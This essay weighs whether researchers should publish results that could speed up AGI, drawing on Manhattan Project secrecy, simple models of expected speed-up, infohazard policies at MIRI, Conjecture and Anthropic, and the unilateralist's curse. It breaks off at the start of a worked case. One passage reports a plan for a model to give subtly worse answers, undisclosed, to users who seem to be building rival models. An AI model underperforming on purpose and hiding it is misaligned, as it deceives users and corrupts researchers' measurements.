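In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the discovery of element 93, which pointed towards plutonium, and British physicists protested the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then setting up a committee to review uranium papers before journals decided whether to print them. The committee had no legal power. Authors cooperated partly because they could still claim credit after the war, since the journals recorded when each paper arrived. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues discovered plutonium a few months after the element 93 paper, but their own papers did not appear until 1946.

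Censoring fission research also revealed that secret work was under way. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject in American and British journals. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, but Flerov reached the right conclusion from the missing papers alone. He could do this because the same physicists had published constantly until 1940. Someone trying the same with an AI laboratory today would learn much less, because most of the leading ones disclose almost none of their methods.

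| Secret | When the clock starts | How it became public | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many neutrons fission releases | Experiments of March 1939 | Physicists in New York and Paris published | Weeks |
| Pure graphite works in a reactor | Measurement in spring 1940 | The US government described its reactors in August 1945 | About 5 years |
| Design of GPT-4 | Release in March 2023 | Unconfirmed leak | 4 months |
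| How to train a model like o1 | Announcement in September 2024 | DeepSeek published its own method | 130 days |

The AI methods in the table were secret for longer than the times listed, which are counted from when the public heard of the product. Even so, the graphite result stayed secret far longer. Few laboratories could have repeated the measurement properly, Bothe's mistake gave the Germans a reason to stop trying, and the people who knew the result had no product to sell. Once the US government had taken control, it could also imprison people for talking. AI companies sometimes have methods that few others could reproduce, but they have none of the other advantages.

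### Knowledge and industrial capacity

Even someone who knew everything about the atomic bomb in 1942 could not have built one without enormous factories. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times), Gautam Mukunda cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

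The 4% understates the value of knowledge, because designing the plants also required a great deal of it and ignorance added to their cost. The United States built three kinds of uranium plant, as well as reactors for plutonium, because nobody knew which would succeed. When the government published its official account of the project in August 1945, readers learned which methods had worked. The Soviet Union, which also had detailed reports from spies, still took four years to test a bomb, partly because it had to find enough uranium and build reactors. The historian David Holloway has estimated that espionage saved it one or two years.

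AI differs in that much of the industrial capacity already exists. Mukunda notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone expect about $760 billion in capital spending in 2026, much of it for data centres that can train one kind of model as easily as another. In 1940 a physicist who had learned how to make plutonium still had to wait for someone to build Hanford, the reactor site in Washington State. A company that read about a missing idea for AGI today could start testing it on its existing chips the same week. Most other readers would have to get chips first, though they would need very few if Byrnes is right about how little hardware a brain-like AGI needs.

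## Estimating what a publication would add

A researcher who has found a way for a language model to keep learning after its training ends might ask how much sooner AGI will arrive if she publishes. She can't observe the answer, but she can split the question into parts and roughly estimate each.

### The quantities to estimate

The chance that her result is a missing idea matters most, because for most papers it is close to zero. Most results refine a method that already works, or turn out not to help large models. A method for continual learning is more likely to be a missing idea, since many researchers think AGI needs that ability, but hers may provide only a limited version of it.

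She also needs to estimate the counterfactual delay, which is how long others would have taken to find the result if she had withheld it. Scientists often make the same discovery independently. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes many cases among Nobel Prize-winning papers, including those on the Higgs mechanism in physics. Of 80 papers that the researchers labelled, 34 reported independent simultaneous discoveries. Another 30 came from researchers who had spread one finding over several papers, which doesn't indicate that a rival was close. Such counts show that rivals are often close to the same result. They don't measure how long a discovery would have taken when no rival was close, which is when withholding matters most.

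AI may be shortening the delay for some kinds of result but not others. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) mentions a group that used a simple model and very little computing power to improve on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried. METR would have expected such a tool to speed up progress generally, and was puzzled in August that it hadn't. The discovery of software flaws had sped up much more than other work, perhaps only because people were spending so much on it.

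Publishing a result brings AGI forward only if people would otherwise have had to wait for that result. If AGI also needs data centres that will take four years to build, publishing an idea that others would find in two years saves no time. Somebody also has to notice the paper and use it, and large companies already have more ideas than they have the computing power to test.

Finally, she has to estimate how much the result would help safety. Here too, she should count only the help that safety researchers would use and would not soon get anyway.

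### What one missing idea is worth

Suppose AGI needs k more ideas, teams search for all of them at once, and each idea takes three years to find on average. Suppose too that the time already spent searching for an idea doesn't make finding it in the coming month any more likely. AGI becomes possible when someone finds the last idea.

Publishing one of the ideas today brings that moment forward only if it would have been the last to turn up. Otherwise, people would still have been waiting for another. With k equally difficult ideas, the chance that a particular one comes last is 1/k. If it does come last, people who have all the others still wait three years for it on average, because their earlier searching has not brought it any closer. If m is the average time to find an idea, the expected saving is

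saving = (1/k) × m = m/k

Comparing the total waiting times gives the same result. Finding all k ideas takes m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) years on average, and publishing one removes the 1/k term. With three ideas missing and m = 3, the average wait falls from 5.5 years to 4.5.

If each idea instead makes sense only after the one before it, people must find them in order. The average total is then k × m years, and publishing the next idea saves three years on average, whether one idea is missing or ten. The saving is the same if discoveries come in a single stream, one every three years on average, as in the Erlang model.

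The researcher doesn't know that her result is a missing idea. If she gives it a 1% chance, she multiplies each saving by 0.01.

| Missing ideas | Saving if teams seek all at once | With a 1% chance | Saving if ideas come in order | With a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 11 days | 3 years | 11 days |
| 3 | 1 year | 4 days | 3 years | 11 days |
| 10 | 0.3 years | 1 day | 3 years | 11 days |

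An expected 11 days means a 99% chance of no effect and a 1% chance of a saving that averages three years.

The model leaves out several things, and most of them lower the estimate. It assumes that AGI needs only ideas. If one idea is missing and the necessary data centres are four years away, there is a 26% chance that others still won't have found the idea when the data centres are ready. Publishing saves time only in that case, so the average saving falls from three years to about nine and a half months. The model also assumes that someone able to use the paper will do so. If the chance is one in five, the 11-day estimate falls to about two days.

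The formula also assumes that each team stops work once someone finds its idea. If the teams instead join the search for the remaining ideas and are equally good at it, the whole search is shorter, but publishing one idea at the start still saves m/k.

The table may also understate the expected saving when many ideas are missing. It keeps the chance that her result is a missing idea at 1%, but if ten ideas are missing, her result has ten chances to be one of them. If that raises the probability to 10%, the expected saving is 11 days again, even when teams seek all ten ideas at once.

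One dispute gives some sense of scale. The safety researcher Paul Christiano worked on preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from 2017 to 2020. After it contributed to ChatGPT's success, critics argued that the work had sped up AI. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that other methods worked nearly as well and that people would have developed RLHF anyway. In the discussion under the post, one participant estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Another put that at 2–5% of total AI investment and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The first participant thought that this money was aimed more directly at AGI than other AI investment and might count for three to five times as much.

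These were guesses from early 2023, when nobody knew how much spending on AI would grow. If they are roughly right, an expected 11 days from a single paper is a large effect, and most papers have less than a 1% chance of containing a missing idea.

Some critics in that discussion argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work had no effect. The reply was that most science matters because it makes things happen sooner. If others will find a result anyway, a researcher has reason to expect that withholding it would cause only a short delay, but still has to estimate how short.

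### Four states of the world

If the recipe is already public, no paper can supply a missing idea, and AGI still requires money, chips and engineering. A paper can still bring AGI forward by making training cheaper. When computing power grows fourfold a year, a 10% cut in the cost of training equals about four weeks of growth. The paper saves those four weeks only if nobody else would have found the same improvement before AGI arrives. If others would need six months on average and AGI is three years away, the chance that they still lack the improvement by then is about 1 in 400, and the expected saving is under two hours. If AGI is six months away, the chance is 37% and the expected saving is ten days. These estimates leave out any research that the cheaper training makes possible in the meantime, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

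A few companies may each privately know the whole method for building AGI. If so, publishing part of it would barely change when the first AGI is built, because those companies would learn nothing new. It would help their competitors catch up, which may be good or bad. But if the companies each know different parts, publication could make the first AGI arrive much sooner, because a paper may supply the part that one of them lacks.

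A paper can bring AGI forward the most when one or two ideas are missing and nobody has them. If her idea is one of them, publishing it saves three years or one and a half on average. The idea may also be hard to recognise, since a design that lacks one part can perform as badly as one that lacks five.

If many of the ideas needed for AGI are still missing, publishing one of them usually brings AGI closer by months or less, unless people have to find them in order. A safety result also has more time to become useful in that case, and others have more time to rediscover whatever a researcher withholds.

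### Why being unsure does not settle the matter

The researcher can't tell which of these states she is in. Her uncertainty doesn't imply that she should keep quiet, or that secrecy is pointless until someone shows that a danger exists.

Suppose she gives each state a 25% chance. She counts "one or two" missing ideas as one and "many" as ten, and gives her result a 1% chance of being a missing idea in the states where ideas are missing. Publishing would then bring AGI closer by an expected 0 days if the recipe is public, 0 if a few hold it, 11 if one idea is missing and 1 if ten are, for an average of 3 days. If her only concern is preparation, AGI arriving three days sooner means three fewer days of safety work. She should therefore publish if her paper would save safety researchers ten days, but not if it would save them half a day. She is equally unsure in both cases, so the decision depends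 on how much the result helps safety.

If AGI is very dangerous, a result that reduces the danger is worth proportionally more, so a small chance that a paper would do great harm shouldn't by itself decide against publishing. A better argument for caution is that a researcher can publish later but can't take a paper back. This is a good reason to wait if she will soon learn something that could change her mind, but otherwise waiting only delays whatever good the paper would do.

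### Whether the missing ability would be cheap to add

Two missing ideas can save the same amount of time even if far more groups could use one than the other. Some abilities have come from pretraining, where each clear improvement has cost several times as much as the last. Adding reasoning to an existing model cost much less, as the Berkeley group's $30 experiment showed.

If continual learning is expensive, her paper will help a handful of companies, which governments can find and talk to. If it is cheap, anyone who can download an open model could try adding it. Suppose that each group able to build AGI has a 5% chance of doing so without adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 23% with five groups and over 99% with a hundred.

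She can estimate this better than most of the other quantities, because she knows what her own experiments cost. But a method that is cheap in a small model may be expensive in a large one. Costs also fall, so a result that only a few companies can afford to use this year may be one that a university can afford in three years. She should therefore ask who could use it by the time the other parts of a recipe are ready.

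### Soares's argument about foundational insights

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows what kind of result she has. In 2018 Nate Soares argued that researchers doing foundational work often can't know this. He led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. MIRI (2018) announced in its strategy update that it would keep most results internal unless someone made the case for releasing them.

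MIRI was pursuing what Soares called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared two forms that success might take. One resembles interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For a number between 1.9 and 2.1, it gives a square root between 1.37 and 1.45. The user learns how large the error could be, but the calculation is no faster. If insights about safety are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, because they make AI more reliable without making it more powerful.

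The other form resembles probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. An insight of this kind might lead to more capable AI by a route that nobody could have predicted when the insight appeared. Since researchers can't easily tell which kind they have, Soares argued for delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

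A small example supports him. In 2022, researchers designed a language model called H3 using findings from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Safety researchers value this work as a way to check what a model is doing. It had identified parts of transformers that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. H3's designers saw that state-space models were bad at simple tasks of this kind, and changed the design until it could do them. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that H3 would probably not bring AGI much closer, but took it as a reason to worry about publishing interpretability research. A reply under the case study said that no advance inspired by interpretability had continued to help as models grew, though a single one that did could matter a great deal.

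Later work has weakened that reply. In December 2023 Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, and Albert Gu published Mamba, whose basic block simplifies H3's, and developers have since used Mamba layers in large models such as Nemotron-H. Interpretability therefore made a modest contribution to a design that works at scale. That contribution still falls well short of supplying a missing idea, since Mamba mainly saves computing power and memory.

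Participants in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* disagreed about how far interpretability can advance without also making AI more capable. One argued that understanding a network well enough to control it means understanding it well enough to improve it. On this view, interpretability has been harmless only because it hasn't yet worked very well. Others answered that many more people work directly on capabilities than on interpretability, so any accidental contribution from safety research will usually be comparatively small. Another participant quoted a writer who would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models, because such tools improve only when thousands of people use them. By his reasoning, a safety result can be worth publishing even when it speeds up AI.

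Soares added that the danger is "relatively less important" if deep learning is already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's insights would have little time to influence it. He didn't want to rely on this argument, because his colleagues disagreed about how near AGI was.

The inference is sound if the recipe is already complete, or if an insight takes a long time to become useful. Soares was thinking of ideas that might follow five or ten years after an insight, which would be too late if AGI arrived in three. But AGI can also be near because one idea is missing and people will probably find it soon. A short forecast alone doesn't rule this out, and a result that supplies the missing idea has the largest effect. AI systems that can read a theoretical paper and test its ideas quickly would also shorten the five or ten years. An improvement that works directly with deep learning matters more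 as AGI gets closer, because others have less time to find it. So Soares's remark applies better to MIRI's slow theoretical work than to a method for continual learning.

If AGI is near, publishing even theoretical work has less benefit as well as less danger. Soares expected that in that case, MIRI's research would help mainly where it applied directly to deep learning systems.

### Whom a publication helps

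A date does not show who gains from a paper. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing helps people who would misuse a technology more than people who would protect against them. They first consider whether attackers could discover the knowledge themselves or get it elsewhere, and whether they could use it. They argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it.

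Which groups are in the zone depends on what the researcher releases. An insight that only a few scientists could have had helps even the strongest groups. Code mostly helps less skilled people, since experts could write it from the paper, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. So the leading laboratories are in the zone if the researcher has a missing idea, but if she has a refinement they already use, they gain nothing and smaller groups gain most.

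Defenders need a remedy that works and a way to distribute it, as well as the published knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields. When someone reports a software flaw, the maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of the building's locks. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys in each building. The balance is even worse for defenders with nuclear weapons, because knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

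Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the locks than the software. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. An update can't fix that habit, and few people would want to lose it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

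Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of science. A commentary on their paper notes that it never explicitly discusses risks to humanity as a whole. In an appendix, they suggest how to apply the framework to accidents, which are closer to the usual worry about AGI. The concern is then that developers will use the research carelessly, and the best defence is to fix the technology itself. That can favour publishing, since outsiders may find the fix, or it can favour waiting until the researcher has found it. This defence is little help if the fix takes longer to find than AGI takes to build.

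Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a short counterfactual delay is not a reason to publish. They say a researcher who expects another group to publish the same result soon should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* likewise calls it dangerous to argue that work matters little if others will soon do the same.

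Suppose five teams have the same result and each plans to publish within a month. If one team kept quiet, it would delay the result by a month at most, but if all five did, the delay might be three years. A researcher on one of these teams needs both estimates, because the first is what she can achieve alone and the second is what a rule could achieve if the other teams followed it. If the others would publish anyway, her silence would give up the benefits of publishing for very little delay.

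### Openness, speed and competition

A publication's effect on competition between developers can matter more than its effect on when AGI arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that openness would probably speed up AI only modestly. If one laboratory chooses to publish more, others waste less effort repeating its work. A rule that makes everyone publish would also reduce repeated work, but companies may invest less in research because they can't keep the profits from it, so the overall effect is unclear. When Bostrom wrote, most leading developers published nearly everything, so a little more openness would have revealed little. They now withhold far more, so releasing it could have a larger effect.

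Bostrom also points out that whether speed is bad depends on what one values. Almost 1% of people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today may want powerful AI sooner, hoping it would save lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care much more about whether it goes safely.

His larger worry is that openness brings competitors closer together. Suppose a developer needs six months to design and test controls after the rest of its system is working. It can do this and still finish first if it has a year's lead, but with only a month's lead it would have to give up first place, perhaps to someone less careful. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. When a few companies know how to build AGI, publishing the method may not change when AGI arrives, but may take away time the leader could have spent on safety.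 This assumes that a leader with time to spare would use it that way.

Secrecy is also risky, because with less competition one developer is more likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But openness can also put a small group in control. Bostrom starts from a model in which every researcher has the same chance of finding each necessary idea. If one person has a 9.5% chance of finding a given idea within ten years, a team of ten has a 63% chance. When nobody shares anything, the team is about 7 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed if AGI needs one idea, and about 290 times as likely if it needs three. When everyone publishes and the winner only has to add the last idea, the team's advantage is roughly proportional to its size. Bostrom concludes that if computing power is plentiful and one last idea determines who builds AGI first, openness makes it more likely that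 a small group will control the future. If computing power is scarce, he concludes that openness instead helps whoever owns the chips.

Bostrom is more favourable to openness about safety methods, which he considers clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outside criticism is especially useful for safety because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. A laboratory can also tell the public what its systems can do and what it plans to build without explaining how it trains them.

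He adds that openness has smaller drawbacks when advanced AI is far off, because whatever a laboratory publishes would have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could start open and close later, though it would then lose any trust it had gained by promising to share. It would also have to know when to close, which is hard when researchers can't agree on how many ideas are missing.

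## Deciding whether, when and to whom to disclose a result

Once a researcher has estimated what her paper would add, she can publish everything, leave out key details, wait, tell only certain people, tell nobody outside her organisation, or drop the work before it produces anything to disclose. Safety researchers often discuss this choice in terms of *infohazards*, which here means information that could do harm if it spread.

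### Publishing with or without the details

Full publication lets anyone check a result, correct it and build on it. It most helps safety researchers who lack the resources to repeat the work. But it is permanent, and trying to reverse it can make matters worse. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together largely from public sources. The case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had printed some of the supposed secrets years earlier, and the government eventually dropped it. The government had also suggested, by suing, that Morland was at least partly right.

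A researcher can instead report what her method achieves without explaining how it works. The details then stay secret until others work them out, which took DeepSeek about four months in the case of o1. Groups with money and skilled engineers are the most likely to do this. Withholding the details may therefore delay a university safety group, which can neither use the method nor check the claim, for longer than it delays a large company. It offers more protection when the missing part is hard to guess or expensive to search for.

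She could also publish the whole paper without promoting it. Thousands of AI papers appear every year and most find few readers, so hers might go unnoticed. That is less likely now that AI systems can search the literature for neglected ideas.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The best-known deliberate delay in AI was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2's weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model and published a paper about it, but released only the smallest of four versions because it worried that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the middle two in May and August and the largest in November.

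OpenAI used the nine months to study the risk with outside researchers. A group at Cornell asked people to rate how credible the models' text was. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so the final release added little to what people could already do. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

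In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the largest model without waiting for the original to be released. Training their version took about $50,000 worth of computing power. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had also tried to copy the model and announced that he would publish the result, but he decided not to after other researchers persuaded him that it would set a bad example.

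The delay therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. It hardly protected the method, because the paper described it and GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier model. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm, since the lack of misuse might mean that it worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The delay did give OpenAI measurements it would otherwise have lacked. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists possible responses to a hazardous result, and it separates continuing the work in private from spending longer thinking about the risks, perhaps with the work paused. A delay is more useful if the researcher decides beforehand what she wants to learn during it, because otherwise she faces the same decision when it ends, with no new evidence.

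### Conjecture's rules on who may know what

A researcher who tells only certain people about a result still gets some of the criticism and help that publishing would bring. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is an unusually detailed public example of how to organise this. Conjecture, a London company led by Connor Leahy, worked on AI safety and expected to find ways of making AI more capable in the process.

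Conjecture's staff label every project secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it. Staff may discuss a private project with a named group, such as the members of another safety organisation, but may not post about it online. One coordinator knows about every secret and private project and settles disputes. Leahy held this role.

Conjecture explains the lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. If only five people know a secret and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all five do so is 77%. These figures assume that people leak independently, and a company that trains its staff well may do better.

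The rules cover published methods as well as new ones. Staff may not let outsiders learn that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the technique. But they may not lie about having secrets. If someone asks, they should say that they follow a policy of hiding certain things and explain why.

This secrecy has drawbacks inside the company as well as outside it. Colleagues on different secret projects can't help each other, even though Conjecture considers most ideas useful only as "brain food" for other people. The rules are also much clearer about who decides than about how to decide. Beyond five examples, they contain little guidance on telling a dangerous result from a harmless one.

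An idea shared in confidence can get out even if nobody knowingly breaks a promise. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* recommends that people keep information secret if the person who told them considers it "exfohazardous", meaning harmful if it gets out, even when they disagree. It also warns that someone who has heard an idea may half-consciously follow a line of research that leads back to it, believe she has discovered it independently, and feel free to publish.

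### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most results internal, partly because it feared helping capabilities research. Another reason was that its researchers had noticed they avoided whole areas of thought because they had not yet worked out where an insight might lead. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and judge its dangers only if somebody wanted to release it.

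MIRI also thought that outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations that any physicist could use. MIRI considered its own work to be at the stage of Faraday's notes. It expected secrecy to reduce outside criticism, make recruiting harder, and leave donors unable to judge whether its work deserved support.

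The research it was protecting included a search for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the start. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI then looked for other plans, and from 2023 it prioritized policy and public communication over research.

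This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. The goal was very ambitious, and most attempts to replace the foundations of a field fail whether or not anyone publishes them. But MIRI has disclosed few details of what it tried, so another group could spend years on the same dead ends. An organisation that keeps its results internal could reduce this risk by releasing the approaches it has abandoned, after checking that nothing in them would help someone build AGI.

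### Not doing the work

A researcher who expects to hide whatever she finds may do better to work on something else. She then has no result that could leak, and she avoids spending years on work that few people will ever use. But she gives up any safety benefit from the research, and other people may do the same research with less care. She also often can't tell in advance whether a finding will need to be hidden. MIRI's researchers held back from ideas because they couldn't predict where those ideas would lead, so they probably avoided many that were harmless and useful.

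### Anthropic's case-by-case review

Anthropic chooses among these options separately for each result. *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explained its general approach, and at the time the company rarely published work on improving capabilities. A reader worried that some of its safety research might also help people build more capable models. An employee replied that Anthropic treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected help to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He declined to say what the company regards as safe, because he thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible.

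Such a review can fit the decision to the result, which a fixed rule can't. But outsiders can't check how Anthropic conducts the review. A company that sells AI also has commercial reasons to withhold a method, and outsiders can't tell whether it withheld one for safety or for profit.

By 2026 Anthropic also had to consider what users might learn from its models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the company planned to make its model give subtly worse answers to people who seemed to be developing leading language models, without telling them. Critics objected that academic researchers could no longer trust their measurements of the model. The plan also lacked a safeguard that Conjecture had, which required staff to admit that they were hiding something. Openly refusing to answer would have protected much the same information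 and let users know about the restriction, but it would also have made the restriction easier to work around.

### The dispute over publishing safety research

In 2024 the safety researcher Tamsin Leake argued that people should discuss nearly all ideas about AI only in private, with safety researchers they trust. She judged a result by whether it helps safety more than capabilities, and thought it almost never does. Far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, she reasoned, so most people who use a published insight will use it to build powerful AI. She thought that drawing attention to an idea could speed up this work even if the idea was already public, and that a small effect did not justify publishing because many small effects add up. She advised researchers with nobody to talk to in private to keep their ideas to themselves.

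Critics replied that most ideas have little effect, and that the valuable thing is knowing which ones work. Finding that out takes experiments, and persuading others takes a good reputation. So an insight that a safety researcher posts without evidence is unlikely to change what a large company does.

Another critic argued that general secrecy would slow safety research far more than it could slow capabilities research. The critic assumed that ten times as many researchers work on capabilities as on safety, that both groups are equally able, and that safety research would slow by 50% if safety researchers stopped publishing. On these assumptions, even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by at most about 10%.

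This is a good argument against making secrecy the rule, but it is about the average paper. A paper that supplied a missing idea could advance capabilities more than thousands of ordinary papers, yet barely change the average. Leake later said she mainly wanted people to consider the effects of publishing, because many released their work without doing so. Her critics could agree that people should consider those effects and still reject her rule.

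*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren Millidge, 2023) gives the fullest criticism of secrecy. Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, initially supported strong secrecy norms. He had often heard people call an idea extremely dangerous, and later learned that it had been in the public literature for years and had not worked very well. Someone who thinks her idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to search the literature or run an experiment, so she never finds out if she is wrong. Researchers also seldom publish failures, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an obvious idea that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

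Beren Millidge argues that claiming to have a dangerous idea makes a person seem both clever and responsible, and nobody can challenge the claim without seeing the idea. A manager can likewise defend a bad decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share. Millidge also thinks the field depends on many people building on each other's work, so a small circle of trusted insiders would miss most of the useful insights.

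He would call a result an infohazard only if there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper does and that it works in real systems at scale. The result must also be new to the field and have no use for safety.

Byrnes answered that these tests would miss the most dangerous results. If AGI needs a new approach, an early piece of that approach may not work at scale, just as the first rockets performed far worse than the aircraft of their day. Byrnes also thinks the danger depends on who is speaking, because a famous researcher who announces the next big idea at a major conference may redirect the field, while few people would listen to an unknown one.

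Both are probably right, but about different results. Most researchers who think they have a dangerous secret actually have a refinement or something that doesn't work, and Millidge's tests would spare them years of needless secrecy. But if the result is an idea still missing for building AGI, his requirement that it work at scale could give a false sense of safety. His requirement that a result have no use for safety is also too strict, because it would clear for publication any method that helps safety a little and capabilities a lot.

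Byrnes adds that if capabilities researchers will probably publish the same result before AGI arrives, a safety researcher can often wait and work on something else. She loses little by waiting if safety work doesn't need the result yet, and nothing if the idea turns out to be wrong. But staying silent also achieves little if the capabilities researchers are close to the result.

### Sharing what models can do

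Disclosing what a model can do poses a different problem from disclosing how to improve it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued for releasing much more information about capabilities, including test tasks, results, and the strengths and weaknesses of particular agents. He was advising ARC Evals (later METR), whose first report on GPT-4 and Claude had left out many such details.

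Christiano's main reason is that people take poor precautions when they underestimate AI. A company that thinks its model is harmless will guard the weights badly, and governments tend to act once they see what systems can do. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published tests mostly inform everyone else. He made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

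He also thought that a later slowdown would offset some of the speed-up, because easy improvements developers make to agents now won't be left to make when spending is higher. He guessed that each day of speed-up now would slow progress by half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He guessed that a day of preparation is worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. If the later slowdown is only 0.2 days, speeding up does net harm.

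A commenter under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* agreed that sharing the information was good overall but doubted Christiano's further claim that better agents improve safety. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that people could read and approve, while the commenter expected developers to train them more and more on the final result of complicated tasks. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training, which supports the commenter's prediction, although models still write out much of their reasoning. The case for publishing test results doesn't depend on Christiano's claim about agents, but it is weaker when a company's announcement of a new ability also reveals the method behind it, as happened with o1.

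### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups may hold the same result, and each may decide about it without consulting the others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed why this leads to too much disclosure. Suppose five groups hold a result that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe and publishing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

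1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose a result, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one discloses it is 65%. This can happen even if no group is reckless, because the most optimistic group can make the result public on its own. If the groups reason in the same way, their errors will coincide and the chance will be closer to 10%.

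One remedy is for the groups to vote. If the five groups publish only when at least three judge the result safe, the chance of a mistake falls from 41% to about 0.9%. Voting requires the groups to know about each other, describe the result well enough for the others to judge it, and accept a decision they disagree with. Finding the other groups may itself spread the idea. A trusted third party could reduce that risk by collecting their judgements without passing on the details.

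A group that can't identify the others who hold the same result can still take their likely judgments into account. Its decision to publish matters most if all the others have chosen to keep quiet, so it should consider what their silence would imply about the result's safety. Suppose a result is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each group judges correctly 90% of the time. A group that judges the result safe should be 90% confident. If it then learned that four others had independently judged the result harmful, the chance that the result was safe would fall to about 1 in 730. In practice, silence is weaker evidence than this, since the other groups may not have found the result.

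Christiano accepts a version of the remedy. He writes that small groups should not act alone against the consensus on a risk, and that he would be less sure about sharing if most people in a relevant community opposed it. He believed most safety researchers agreed with him, but he cited no survey.

The curse works in reverse when any one person can block a useful result. Suppose five people must all approve a harmless paper that would help safety, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 41%. Conjecture's policy carries this risk because it allows a private project to be published only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Anyone may ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. These rules suit a company that thinks a leak could be catastrophic, but they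 will also block good safety work. A majority vote guards against both errors, though a group that fears one of them much more than the other could reasonably require more than a majority.

### A worked case

Suppose a university team of four finds a change to training that lets a model learn a new task from a third as many examples. The change also makes the model easier to interpret, because more of its internal units each represent a single recognisable concept. The figures below are invented, but a real team would have to guess the same kinds of figures.

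The team first checks that it has something to disclose. It searches the literature and finds two older papers that contain part of the idea. It then repeats its experiment on a model ten times larger, and both effects hold. Two outside researchers who have promised confidentiality make their own estimates before seeing the team's, and the team uses the middle value for each quantity.

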